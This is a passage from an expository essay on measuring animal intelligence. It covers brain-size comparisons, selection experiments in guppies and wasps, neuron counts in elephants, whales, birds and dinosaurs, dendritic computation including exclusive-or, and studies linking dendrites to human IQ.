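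Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018), in *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, found that the size of the cylinder can greatly affect performance. Eight pet cats succeeded in 98.75% of trials with a glass cylinder 18.5 centimetres across, better than gorillas or jackdaws. With a plastic cylinder 9.5 centimetres across, which forced them to use a paw, the same cats succeeded in 73.75% of trials, worse than wolves. They had used the large cylinder first, so practice should have helped them with the small one. In a follow-up with a flat transparent barrier, the cats rarely failed when the food was nine centimetres behind it, but failed about half the time when the food touched it.

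A cat could therefore rank with the apes or below the wolf, depending on the equipment. Only eight cats were tested, but each was compared with itself, so differences between individuals cannot explain the drop. Ranking 36 species requires apparatus that is equally easy to use with hands, paws and beaks, and it is not obvious how anyone would establish that.

### Healy and Rowe's criticism

The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe had already criticised this approach in 2007. They argued that a brain has many parts that do different jobs, so it is unclear what a correlation with its total size means. If a bird that hides food has a larger brain than one that doesn't, the extra tissue might serve memory, vision or something unrelated to hiding food. A correlation also cannot show whether the larger brain caused the behaviour.

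Experiments could, in principle, answer the second objection. Researchers can breed animals from the same stock for larger or smaller brains, keep them in the same conditions, and then test them. This removes many of the differences that confuse comparisons between species.

### Guppies with larger brains

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, bred guppies, a small tropical fish, for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies. They couldn't weigh the brain of a living guppy, so they let pairs breed first, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* gives the details. The team started with three populations of 75 pairs. In each population, they bred one line from the offspring of parents with the largest brains for their body length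 and another from the offspring of those with the smallest.

After two generations, the brains in the large-brained lines were about 9% larger. The fish then had to learn whether food came with a card showing two symbols or one showing four. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones, but large-brained males did not. But the large-brained fish also had smaller guts, by 20% in males and 8% in females, and produced 19% fewer offspring, according to Scientific American.

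Healy and Rowe suggested other explanations for the females' success. One was that the small-brained fish might not have eaten during training, and so never had the chance to connect the food with the card. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013), Kotrschal's team replied that the fish got no other food during the experiment and that all of them ate every day. This rules out the possibility that some fish went unrewarded, but it doesn't prove that each fish had looked at both cards.

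Healy and Rowe also wondered whether large-brained fish preferred four symbols to two. The team had tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no significant difference in preference (p = 0.192), whereas the trained fish differed clearly (p = 0.006). This helps the team's case, but a significant result in only one group does not establish that the trained and untrained fish differed. The team would have needed to compare the two effects directly.

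A third suggestion was that animals with larger brains need more energy, so they are hungrier and try harder. In a separate test of 24 females, the large-brained ones were no more eager to eat. A sample that small could miss a modest difference, but the trend was in the opposite direction.

Personality is another possible explanation, because a bolder fish might do better at a task without being a better learner. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues found that the large-brained lines also had more "proactive" personalities (*Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size Reveals a Positive Genetic Correlation*, 2014).

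Later experiments make a general advantage more plausible. Food may have been the wrong reward for males, so Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, put a female at the end of a maze. Large-brained males learned the route faster. A single quirk of appetite or eyesight is unlikely to explain success with both cards and mazes, although boldness might help with either.

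Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, found more mixed results. By the fifth generation, the lines differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in neuron number. The team trained 96 females from the seventh generation to find food under either a red or a yellow disc, then switched the rewarded colour ten times. Both groups learned the first colour equally well. After the switches, large-brained fish learned slightly faster within each week, but neither group learned that the rewarded colour would keep switching, and both did worse as the experiment went on.

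Boussard and colleagues also inferred that the large-brained fish had better memories, because these fish made *more* mistakes in the first trial after each switch. That trial came after a two-day break, and a fish that remembered the old rule would choose the wrong disc. The inference is reasonable, since the two groups had performed equally well before the break. But a fish could also make this mistake because it was slower to give up a habit, and a test without a switch would have measured memory more directly.

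### Wasps that gained nothing

The anthropologist Leslie Aiello helped develop the theory that large brains evolve at the expense of the gut. In the National Geographic article *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, she said she was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies". The wasp experiment by van der Woude and colleagues supports her caution.

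The wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* lays its eggs in fly pupae. The team bred these wasps for 25 generations, selecting for either a high or a low ratio of head width to body length, since the brain almost fills the head. The large-brained lines had 16% more neuropil, the tissue where neurons connect, than the small-brained lines, despite having slightly shorter bodies. The wasps then spent an hour with fly pupae while smelling either vanilla or chocolate, and were later exposed to the other smell without pupae. The team let them choose between the smells in a T-shaped maze one, three and five days afterwards.

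In an experiment with more than 8,000 wasps, the large-brained and small-brained lines remembered equally well. With so many wasps, a large difference would have been hard to miss. The large-brained wasps also died sooner, and their lives were shorter still if they had been trained. Both lines remembered better than unselected wasps, and the team could not explain why.

The 16% difference in brain size came mainly from a change in the small-brained lines, since the large-brained lines had almost exactly the same volume of neuropil as the unselected wasps. Yet the large-brained wasps died sooner than the unselected ones. Absolute brain size cannot explain that, but a brain that is large for a smaller body might, and so might the smaller body itself. These volumes come from only nine brains in each group.

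The location of the extra tissue may explain why memory didn't improve. In the large-brained lines, only the antennal lobes, which process smells, took up a larger share of the brain, while the mushroom bodies' share stayed the same. In earlier work on wasps that differed in size because of their food, the larger ones had relatively larger mushroom bodies and better memories. This fits Healy and Rowe's complaint about total brain size, because similar increases in the total can involve different tissue. The team did not test whether the large-brained wasps had a keener sense of smell, so the larger brains may have had a benefit that a memory test would miss.

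Other researchers did the reverse and bred *Nasonia* for fast learning. According to *What are the costs of learning?*, the wasps readily formed new associations within ten generations, but their brains and the parts of their brains did not differ in size from those of unselected wasps. Their learning must have improved through something that volume doesn't measure, such as the connections between neurons or the chemistry of their synapses.

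## Neuron counts

Brain mass includes glia, blood vessels and the insulation around axons as well as neurons. If mental capacity depends on neurons, counting them should be more informative than weighing the brain. Counting was slow until 2005, when the Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent published a quicker method. Researchers have since used it on more than 200 vertebrate species. Herculano-Houzel argues from the results that the number of neurons in the pallium predicts an animal's mental capacity better than any measure of size.

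### Counting nuclei in dissolved tissue

The method, called the isotropic fractionator, turns the brain into an even liquid. Neurons are crowded in some parts of a brain and sparse in others, so a small piece of solid tissue may be misleading, but every drop of a well-shaken liquid is much like the next. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, describe the steps:

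1. They hardened the tissue with a preservative, cut it into blocks and weighed each block.
2. They ground up each block in detergent, which dissolves the outer membranes of the cells but leaves the nuclei whole.
3. They added a dye that binds to DNA and glows under a microscope, then measured the volume of the liquid and shook it.
4. They counted the nuclei in four tiny samples and scaled up to the whole volume, which gave the number of cells.
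5. They treated another sample with an antibody to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of neurons, and checked at least 500 nuclei to see what share had taken it up. That share of the cells are neurons.

Suppose a sample of a ten-thousandth of a millilitre contains 150 nuclei, and the block yielded 50 millilitres of liquid. The block then had 150 × 10,000 × 50 = 75 million cells. If 25 of 500 nuclei carry the antibody, 5% of the cells, or 3.75 million, are neurons.

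The arithmetic assumes that the investigator has collected every cell and each cell has exactly one nucleus, as *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* (2025) points out. The antibody misses a few kinds of neuron. According to *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, a study of eight carnivorous mammals, these neurons are too few to affect the totals for the main parts of the brain. For *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (2022), a survey of reptiles, birds and mammals, the investigators counted extra samples whenever the counts from the first ones differed too much.

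The main alternative is stereology, in which an investigator cuts the brain into slices, counts the cells inside small boxes placed at random within them, and multiplies the cell density by the volume of the region. When done carefully, the two methods usually give similar counts, but they give very different ones for whales.

### Why brains of equal mass hold different numbers

Neurons vary greatly in size, especially counting their branches, and a gram of tissue holds fewer of them when they are large. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 3,661 neurons per milligram in the grey matter of an elephant's cortex, where the cell bodies lie, compared with 21,450 in people and as many as 122,232 in mice. Other cells are packed at roughly the same density in all mammals, so the differences come mainly from the neurons.

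In most mammals, species with more cortical neurons also have larger neurons, so doubling the number of neurons roughly triples the mass of the cortex. In primates, neurons grow much less as their number increases, and doubling the number slightly more than doubles the mass. The difference grows with the size of the cortex. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues calculate from the trends in other species that a cortex as heavy as the minke whale's, which weighs 2,052 grams, would have 3.4 billion neurons in a typical non-primate and 35.9 billion in a primate.

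### Herculano-Houzel's argument

Herculano-Houzel's case for counting neurons comes down to this:

1. Neurons are the basic units that process information in a brain.
2. A neuron in one species can do about as much as a neuron in another.
3. An animal with more neurons can therefore process more information, whatever the size of its brain or body.
4. The pallium does the processing on which flexible behaviour depends.
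5. The number of neurons in the pallium therefore limits an animal's mental capacity, and is the best neural predictor of it.

The second statement is the least secure premise, and Avelino-de-Souza's team, which includes Herculano-Houzel, gives a reason to doubt it. All the cortical neurons in a minke whale contain a protein involved in producing heat, compared with about 35% in its hoofed relatives on land. If whale neurons use much of their energy to keep the brain warm, they may have less left for signalling. Whale neurons also have shorter dendrites than giraffe neurons, so each may receive less information.

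The last step, from a limit on what an animal can do to a prediction of what it does, is also large, since the animal could fall well short of the limit. Herculano-Houzel could reply that neurons use a lot of energy, so natural selection would be unlikely to preserve billions that did nothing. But those neurons might do something other than flexible thinking, such as hearing or controlling muscles. The African elephant seems to be an example.

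### The elephant's cerebellum

Herculano-Houzel's team counted the neurons of one adult male African elephant and found three times as many as in a person.

| Animal | Brain mass | All neurons | In the cerebellum | In the cortex | Elsewhere | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | About 1,500 g | 86 billion | 69 billion (80%) | 16.3 billion | 0.7 billion | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |
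| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 250.7 billion (97.5%) | 5.6 billion | 0.7 billion | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 57.5 billion | 54.2 billion (94%) | 3.2 billion | 0.09 billion | Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues |

An elephant has far more neurons than a person in total, but only about a third as many in the cortex. Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that the combined number in the cortex and cerebellum was the best guide to cognition. By that measure, the elephant has 256 billion neurons and a person about 85 billion. After counting the elephant's neurons, her team concluded that the superior abilities of humans are associated with the number of neurons in the cortex, not the whole brain.

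The team started from the belief that people are cleverer than elephants and seems to have chosen the count that agreed with it. The belief is surely right, but a count chosen this way isn't independent evidence for the ranking.

The choice also greatly affects the result. If a cerebellar neuron counts for some fraction *w* of a cortical one, a person scores 16.3 + 69*w* and an elephant 5.6 + 250.7*w*, in billions. The elephant scores higher if *w* is more than about 0.06, meaning that a cerebellar neuron contributes more than about a seventeenth as much to cognition as a cortical one. It may contribute less than that, but Herculano-Houzel's own team notes that the cerebellum is connected with the entire cortex, including the parts involved in planning, and contributes to cognition.

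A better defence is that investigators can find out what a region does without first ranking the animals. Damage to the cerebellum mainly disturbs movement, and people can be conscious without one. Nearly all mammals also have about four cerebellar neurons for every cortical one, which suggests that the two structures work together. At that ratio the elephant would need only about 24 billion cerebellar neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the rest process other signals, perhaps from the trunk or from the very low sounds that elephants use to communicate. If these extra neurons don't count towards cognition, people outrank elephants whatever the value of *w*.

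The elephant's cerebellum is plausibly large because of the trunk, but nobody has traced the connections that would confirm this. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* (2025) reports that the trunk contains about 90,000 separate bundles of muscle. It also reports that the relative size of the cerebellum is about 15% greater in African elephants, which pinch objects with the tip of the trunk, than in Asian elephants, which wrap the trunk around them. This difference fits the explanation, but a comparison of two species is weak evidence. The brown bear has no trunk but has 37 cerebellar neurons for each cortical one, partly because its cortex has unusually few neurons. Echolocating bats, which depend on sound, have the ordinary ratio.

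Knowing what a brain region does also doesn't show that all its neurons should count equally. Parts of the cortex process vision or control muscles too, and some of Herculano-Houzel's colleagues would prefer to count only the areas that combine different kinds of information. The fairest test would be to decide which neurons to count, then test that rule on animals that weren't used to choose it.

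### The crowded forebrains of parrots and crows

Birds nearly provide such a test. A bird's pallium looks different from a mammal's cortex, but biologists have matched some parts of the two by function. *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, a review, describes a region towards the back of the pallium that functions like the mammalian prefrontal cortex and is essential for holding back and planning actions. This similarity doesn't depend on how many neurons either region has.

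In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues published neuron counts for parrots and songbirds, the group that includes crows. *Bird brains*, a commentary on the result, reports that these birds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A larger share of the birds' neurons is also in the forebrain. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* gives ratios of neurons in the pallium to neurons in the cerebellum, calculated from Olkowicz's data: 1.6 in parrots, 0.98 in songbirds, 0.7 in other birds and 0.26 in mammals.

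Parrots and crows have as many forebrain neurons as some monkeys with much larger brains, according to *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*. This helps to explain why jackdaws could match gorillas at reaching around a transparent tube, despite having brains about a hundredth of the size. For comparisons between birds and mammals, neuron number is a better proxy for mental capacity than brain mass.

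Counting neurons still doesn't put ravens level with great apes. A chimpanzee's brain is about 25 times the size of a raven's and has 6 to 7 billion neurons in its cortex, so the raven has far fewer neurons even though they are packed much more tightly. Yet *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports similar performance across a range of tasks. Either ravens are more capable than their neuron count suggests, or these tasks were, like the transparent tube task, too easy to separate them from apes.

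### Two counts of a whale's cortex

For about a decade, whales seemed to be the best counterexample to Herculano-Houzel's argument. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014), Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues used stereology to count neurons in ten long-finned pilot whales, which are large dolphins. The neocortex, which makes up nearly all of a mammal's cortex, had a volume of 1,209 cubic centimetres and about 31 million neurons per cubic centimetre. The mean total was 37.2 billion neurons, nearly twice the number that earlier stereology had found in humans. They concluded that the number of cortical neurons does not explain why people are cleverer than whales.

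Their argument also depends on humans being cleverer than pilot whales, but a defender of neuron counts could say the opposite. Mortensen's team acknowledges that the mental abilities of pilot whales are unknown because most research on dolphin cognition has used captive bottlenose dolphins.

The larger problem is that the count may be wrong. Herculano-Houzel and others had predicted, from the brains of hoofed mammals, that a pilot whale's cortex would have only about 3 billion neurons. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues tested the same reasoning on a minke whale, whose cortex stereologists had estimated in 2007 to have 12.8 billion neurons. Using the fractionator, they found 3.2 billion, close to the 3.4 billion predicted. This match is good evidence for the reasoning, although the 3.2 billion figure comes from counting the neurons in half of one brain and doubling the result. Herculano-Houzel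 edits the journal that published the study, but she took no part in the review.

Undersampling does not fully explain the higher figure, although Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame it because the 2007 team counted at most 215 neurons per brain. Counting about 200 neurons produces a random error of around 7%, and random errors make an estimate too low as often as too high. The estimates for Mortensen's ten whales were all between 29 and 46 billion, far above 3 billion. Sampling the wrong regions of the cortex would not be enough to explain the gap either. A cortex with 12.8 billion neurons would have about 11,000 per milligram of grey matter, but the densest block that Avelino-de-Souza's team dissolved had 4,510. Sampling would explain the gap only if the boxes fell mostly within the cortex's densest layers.

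Perhaps the stereologists mistook other cells for neurons, or the antibody failed to stain many of the whale's neurons. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues argue that their method worked because their count of the other cells, 133 billion, roughly matches the stereologists'. But if the antibody had missed 9.6 billion neurons, the team would have counted them as other cells and inflated that total by only about 7%, which is too small a difference for a rough match to rule out.

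Other measurements don't settle the question. An early direct count in fin whales gave 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram, about three times the minke's average but still within the range the fractionator team would expect. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* (2019) gives about 20,900 per cubic millimetre for the common dolphin. That figure is the unweighted average of six layers, whose densities range from about 2,900 in the outermost to about 50,800 in the next. The outermost layer is thick in whales and dolphins, so weighting the layers by thickness would lower the average.

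The lower count seems more likely because it fits what we know about other mammals, but it is still uncertain.

Avelino-de-Souza's team kept the other half of the minke's brain for microscopy, so someone could count its neurons by stereology, using far more samples, and compare the results directly.

The lower neuron count means the whale is no longer a counterexample, but it doesn't show how intelligent whales are. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues expect the minke's abilities to lie between those of monkeys and great apes, because its cortical neuron count does. This ranking puts the minke roughly level with macaws, which weigh less than the whale's brain. The researchers rightly say that claims of near-human intelligence in whales lack solid behavioural evidence, but their own ranking lacks it too.

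### Neuron counts tested against behaviour

Few studies have compared neuron counts with behaviour directly. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) know of only one that used actual counts and accounted for the resemblance between related species. In that study, Daniel Sol and colleagues (2022) found that birds with more neurons in the pallium more often invent new ways of feeding in the wild. Innovation was linked to both the absolute number of neurons and the number relative to body size, so the result supports using neuron counts but doesn't show that body size is irrelevant.

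Research on bird innovation relies on reports from birdwatchers and ornithologists. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* (2021) describes a database of more than 3,800 such reports from 204 journals, each of a bird eating a new food or using a new technique. These reports have an advantage over laboratory tasks because they record what birds do in ordinary life. But people watch some species much more than others, and a bird that never needs a new food has little reason to invent anything. The same study found no correlation between innovation and brain size in 144 species that people had introduced to new places.

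Ostriches and emus show how a reputation for poor cognition can influence the results. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* (2013) states that absolute brain size fails to predict innovation in birds because large-bodied groups like these have poor cognitive skills. But *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* (2025) reports innovation in palaeognaths, the group that includes both birds. A shortage of field reports is therefore weak evidence that a species can't innovate.

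Another difficulty, raised by Caspar and colleagues, is that neuron number depends strongly on body size. They calculate that body mass accounts for about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron number among mammals, 90% among primates and 60% among birds. People have about as many neurons as expected for a primate of our weight. If bigger bodies need more forebrain neurons, part of any count reflects the needs of the body rather than mental capacity.

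However, the correlation doesn't prove that larger bodies need the extra neurons. Large animals eat more and so can support more neurons, whatever they use them for. The table above also gives some reason for doubt. Outside the cortex and cerebellum, an elephant manages its body with the same 0.7 billion neurons as a person, and a minke whale of several tonnes has only 88 million. The whale's count may be low partly because it has no legs to control.

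Comparisons within a species avoid most of these problems, but the results so far are mixed. Guppies bred for larger brains have more neurons and did better on some tests, whereas a study of laboratory mice found no link between neuron number and performance. Studies of people suggest a moderate link that differs between the sexes, but they estimated neuron number indirectly. Caspar and colleagues reasonably conclude that neuron number is one of many influences on cognition, and too noisy a predictor to show what a particular species can do.

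### The neurons of *Tyrannosaurus*

In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated how many neurons extinct dinosaurs had in their forebrains. From these estimates she proposed that large theropods such as *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared key mental features with monkeys and apes. Caspar and colleagues disputed this in 2024.

Inferring an extinct animal's behaviour from its neuron count takes three steps. The investigator estimates brain size from the cavity in a fossil skull, converts it into a number of neurons using a trend from living animals, and infers behaviour from living animals with similar numbers. The first step is uncertain because a reptile's brain may fill only part of the cavity. The second depends on whether the neurons of *Tyrannosaurus* were packed like a bird's or a reptile's, and birds have far more neurons than reptiles of the same body mass.

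These uncertainties multiply. If the estimates of brain size and neuron density could each be off by a factor of three in either direction, the highest possible neuron count would be 81 times the lowest. A person has only about ten times as many cortical neurons as a rhesus monkey, so a range that wide would be almost useless for determining which living animal *Tyrannosaurus* resembled.

Better statistics can narrow only part of the range. *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations* (2025) estimates the dinosaur's neuron count by placing it on a family tree of 254 living birds and reptiles, giving more weight to its closer relatives. But the calculation uses Caspar's team's figure for the dinosaur's brain size, so if that figure is wrong, the new estimate will be too.

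A third team, Jensen and colleagues, criticised Caspar for using living reptiles as a guide to the size of the dinosaur's brain. They argued that warm-blooded animals need so much food that they tend to evolve better ways of searching for it, along with larger brains and denser neurons. If *Tyrannosaurus* was warm-blooded, its brain might have been more like a bird's. Caspar and colleagues replied in 2025 that the fossils don't show this pattern. Theropods were probably warm-blooded from early on, yet some lineages kept small, reptile-like brains for about 150 million years. *Majungasaurus*, which lived near the end of that period, had a brain cavity much like a crocodile's.

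In the same reply, Caspar and colleagues withdrew their 2024 argument that whales have more cortical neurons than people but are no more intelligent, because the new minke count made them doubt the figures. They and Jensen's team still disagree about how useful neuron counts are for living animals, but agree that the estimates for dinosaurs are too vague to support conclusions about cognition. Even an exact count would leave the third step in doubt, because *Tyrannosaurus* weighed several tonnes, and large animals tend to have more neurons than their smaller relatives whether or not they are cleverer.

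## Dendrites and synapses

A neuron count treats every neuron as one unit, and Herculano-Houzel's argument holds only if those units are roughly equal. But neurons differ greatly in their dendrites, the branches on which they receive most of their synapses. According to *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence*, pyramidal neurons (the main excitatory cells of the cortex) in the upper layers of the human cortex have dendrites three times as large as those in rodents and macaques, and receive twice as many synapses as the same neurons in rodents. If dendrites do some of the computing, two animals with equal numbers of neurons could have very different mental capacities.

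### How a branch combines its inputs

When a signal reaches a synapse, the sending neuron releases a chemical that opens channels in the receiving dendrite. Charged particles flow through the channels and slightly change the voltage across the membrane. Excitatory synapses push the voltage towards the threshold at which the neuron fires, and inhibitory synapses oppose them. Each change spreads along the branch towards the cell body and weakens on the way. If the combined voltage crosses the threshold, the neuron sends a spike, a brief electrical pulse, down its axon.

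*Local processors* describes the classical view, in which dendrites only pass along their inputs and add them up. The neuron is then a simple on-off unit that fires if the weighted sum of its inputs is high enough.

Real dendrites are more complicated, because some of their channels respond to voltage. The NMDA receptor, for example, passes much more current if the membrane around it is already excited. Two neighbouring synapses can therefore have a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects, and with enough input a branch can produce a spike of its own. The order in which synapses become active also matters. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, simulated a branch with nine synapses and found that the voltage at the cell body depended on whether they became active from the tip inwards or from the cell body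 outwards.

A neuron like this resembles a small network. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a 2003 model by Poirazi and Mel that needed two layers of units to predict a pyramidal neuron's output. The first layer's units corresponded to the branches and the second layer to the cell body.

### The exclusive-or function

Exclusive-or is the standard example of a function that a simple on-off unit cannot compute. Its output is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Many staircase lights work this way, with a switch at the top and another at the bottom. The light is on when only one switch is up, and off when both are up or both are down.

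Suppose a simple unit gives the two inputs weights *a* and *b*, and fires when the total reaches a threshold *t*. To compute exclusive-or, it must stay silent when both inputs are off, so *t* is greater than 0. It must also fire for either input alone, so *a* and *b* are each at least *t*. With both inputs on, the total is then at least 2*t*, which is greater than *t*, so the unit fires when it should be silent, whatever the weights. As *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* explains, the first artificial networks could compute "and", "or" and "not", but exclusive-or required an extra layer. One unit can compute "or", another "and", and a third can fire when the first is on and the second is off.

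A single unit could also compute exclusive-or if its response rose and then fell, so that it fired for one input but not for two. Gidon and colleagues (2020) found such a response in slices of human cortex, as reported in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*. Most spikes are all-or-nothing, but these calcium spikes in the dendrites were largest when the input just reached the threshold and smaller when it was stronger. In the team's computer model of the neuron, described in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, the apical dendrite, which extends towards the surface of the brain, computed exclusive-or. The cell body computed something like "or", and other dendrites computed "and".

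The calcium spikes were recorded in human tissue, but the exclusive-or operation was shown in the model, so Fişek and Häusser (2020), in *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, write that such dendrites can perform it "in principle". The tissue came from people having brain surgery for epilepsy. *Active Dendrites and Local Field Potentials* notes that the same spikes appeared in tissue from tumour patients, which makes it less likely that epilepsy caused them. But the recordings were made in slices, which receive none of their usual inputs. Matthew Larkum, one of Gidon's colleagues, said in a news item reprinted by ECN Berlin that information is missing about how these dendrites operate in a fully active brain.

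A neuron's ability to compute exclusive-or may also depend on when its inputs arrive. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, simulated human neurons of three different shapes, each with two groups of inputs. When the inputs arrived at irregular times, either group alone made the neuron fire, while both together held the dendrite at a high voltage and silenced the neuron. When all the inputs arrived at once, the exclusive-or disappeared. Li and colleagues took the calcium current from Gidon's model, in which it already weakens as the voltage rises, so their simulations show what follows from that property but are not independent evidence that real dendrites have it.

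It is also unclear whether this ability is unique to humans. Fişek and Häusser point out that the spikes resemble some in the rodent cerebellum, and that human and rodent dendrites might differ only in degree. In layer 5, deeper in the cortex, another team found human dendrites less excitable than those of rats. So the discovery is good evidence that a neuron can be more than an on-off unit, but not that human neurons are uniquely powerful.

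### How many artificial units equal one neuron

Exclusive-or needs only three simple units, so it doesn't show how much a whole neuron can do. To find out, Beniaguev and colleagues measured how large an artificial network they needed to imitate one. They fed random input spikes to a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, then trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the simulated neuron would fire.

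Each network's score was the chance that it would give a higher rating to a randomly chosen moment with a spike than to one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A network with seven layers, each 128 units wide, scored 0.991 on the simulated rat neuron. A single hidden unit was enough to imitate a simpler neuron that added up its inputs and fired at a threshold. When the team removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated rat neuron, one layer of 128 units was enough, so those receptors account for most of the difficulty of imitating it.

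The version published in *Neuron*, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the network's depth as five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the team's research centre in Jerusalem, equates one cortical neuron with about 600 to 900 simple artificial ones. Seven layers of 128 units make 896, close to the upper figure. But *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the network did nearly as well with four layers, which would be 512 units.

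In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) then imitated the same simulated neuron about as accurately with far smaller models.

| Imitating model | Adjustable numbers (parameters) |
|---|---|
| Layered network of Beniaguev and colleagues | About 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with a memory | 266,000 |
| Model by Spieler and colleagues | 53,000 |
| The same, with inputs grouped by branch | 8,000 |

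The largest model in the table has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, although both model the same neuron. The layered network has no memory, so it must take in a long stretch of past input at once, with separate weights for different moments. Spieler's team instead used about 20 stored values that fade at different rates, somewhat as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a real cell. They reduced the number of parameters further by first adding up neighbouring inputs on each branch, which worked only because they knew which inputs were neighbours.

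The number of artificial units said to equal one neuron therefore depends largely on the model used to imitate it. Beniaguev and colleagues called their measure an upper bound and expected someone to find smaller networks. Even the smallest successful model wouldn't show how much useful work the neuron does. A dripping tap isn't a sophisticated computer, but predicting exactly when it will drip might also require a complicated model.

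A neuron that takes a seven-layer network to imitate may not be able to learn everything such a network can. Engineers can adjust every weight in the network, but in Beniaguev's comparison only the first layer corresponds to synapses that change with learning. The other layers represent fixed properties of the cell.

Spieler's team trained larger versions of their model, with about 100,000 parameters, on difficult tasks. In one task, the model received an image one pixel at a time and had to decide whether a path joined two dots. It was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the team warned against drawing conclusions about single biological neurons, because these models were larger than the ones that had imitated a neuron and the training method was biologically implausible.

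### Two studies of dendrites and IQ

If dendrites do useful computing, people with larger or more branched ones might score higher on intelligence tests. Two studies from 2018 seem to disagree about this.

Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues (2018), in *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, studied people having surgery for epilepsy or a tumour. To reach the diseased tissue, surgeons had to remove a small block of apparently healthy cortex from the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. The team filled neurons in this tissue with dye and traced their dendrites without knowing the patients' IQs. Patients with higher IQs tended to have longer, more branched dendrites.

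Genç, Fraenz and colleagues (2018), in *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter*, used a type of MRI that tracks the movement of water in the brain. Dendrites and axons restrict this movement, so a mathematical model can estimate how much of the tissue they fill and how widely their directions spread, which Genç and colleagues treat as a marker of branching. People who scored higher on a reasoning test tended to have lower values on both measures.

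| | Goriounova and colleagues | Genç and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 25 surgical patients | 259 healthy adults, then 498 others |
| Method | Traced 72 neurons under a microscope | Estimated from MRI scans of the whole cortex |
| Amount of dendrite | Length per neuron: r = 0.51 | Density of dendrites and axons: r = −0.13, then −0.10 |
| Branching | Branch points per neuron: r = 0.46 | Spread of directions: r = −0.21, then −0.15 |

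Goriounova's correlations are much larger but much less certain. With 25 people, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.14 to 0.75. The first MRI study of brain volume and IQ also reported 0.51, and later estimates were about half that. Half the patients contributed no more than two neurons. The average IQ of all 46 patients in the wider study was about 90, and 41 of them were taking drugs for epilepsy, some of which can slow thinking. Goriounova's team found no relation between the cells' properties and the patients' history of illness, but they could easily have missed one with a sample this small.

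The team also proposed a mechanism for the link between dendrite size and IQ. In simulations, neurons with larger dendrites could follow faster changes in their input, up to 400 or 500 cycles a second, compared with about 200 for neurons with small ones. In recordings from 31 patients, spikes rose more slowly when a neuron fired repeatedly, keeping 84% of their initial speed in patients with IQs above 100 and 74% in the others. These results make the link more plausible, though the recordings come from largely the same kind of small sample.

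Genç's correlations come from larger samples of healthy people, but the measurement is indirect. The scan cannot separate dendrites from axons, and a wide spread of directions is not the same as many branches. The result for branching also weakened in the second sample and was no longer statistically significant once the team allowed for the other brain measures, though the result for density remained significant.

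The measurements can both be right, because one is per neuron and the other is per volume of tissue. If people with higher IQs had dendrites 20% longer but 25% fewer neurons in each cubic millimetre, they would have 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 times as much dendrite per cubic millimetre. Goriounova and colleagues suggested something similar, with larger neurons spaced further apart. In 2022, Djai Heyer and others from the same Amsterdam group reported that patients with higher IQs had both larger dendrites and less densely packed neurons in the left temporal lobe, which is encouraging support but not an independent replication.

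The two teams' explanations are harder to reconcile than their data. Genç and colleagues propose that people with high IQs have smaller, less branched dendrites, with unnecessary connections pruned to save energy and reduce noise. Goriounova's tracings contradict this, at least for the temporal lobe. Scanning patients with Genç's method before surgery and then tracing their neurons would test both explanations on the same tissue. For now, neither dendritic length nor density is a reliable enough proxy for a person's intelligence.

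### Complete wiring maps

For a few small animals, researchers have mapped the whole network of neurons. They cut the nervous system into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and trace every neuron from one image to the next. The resulting map, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect and at how many synapses.

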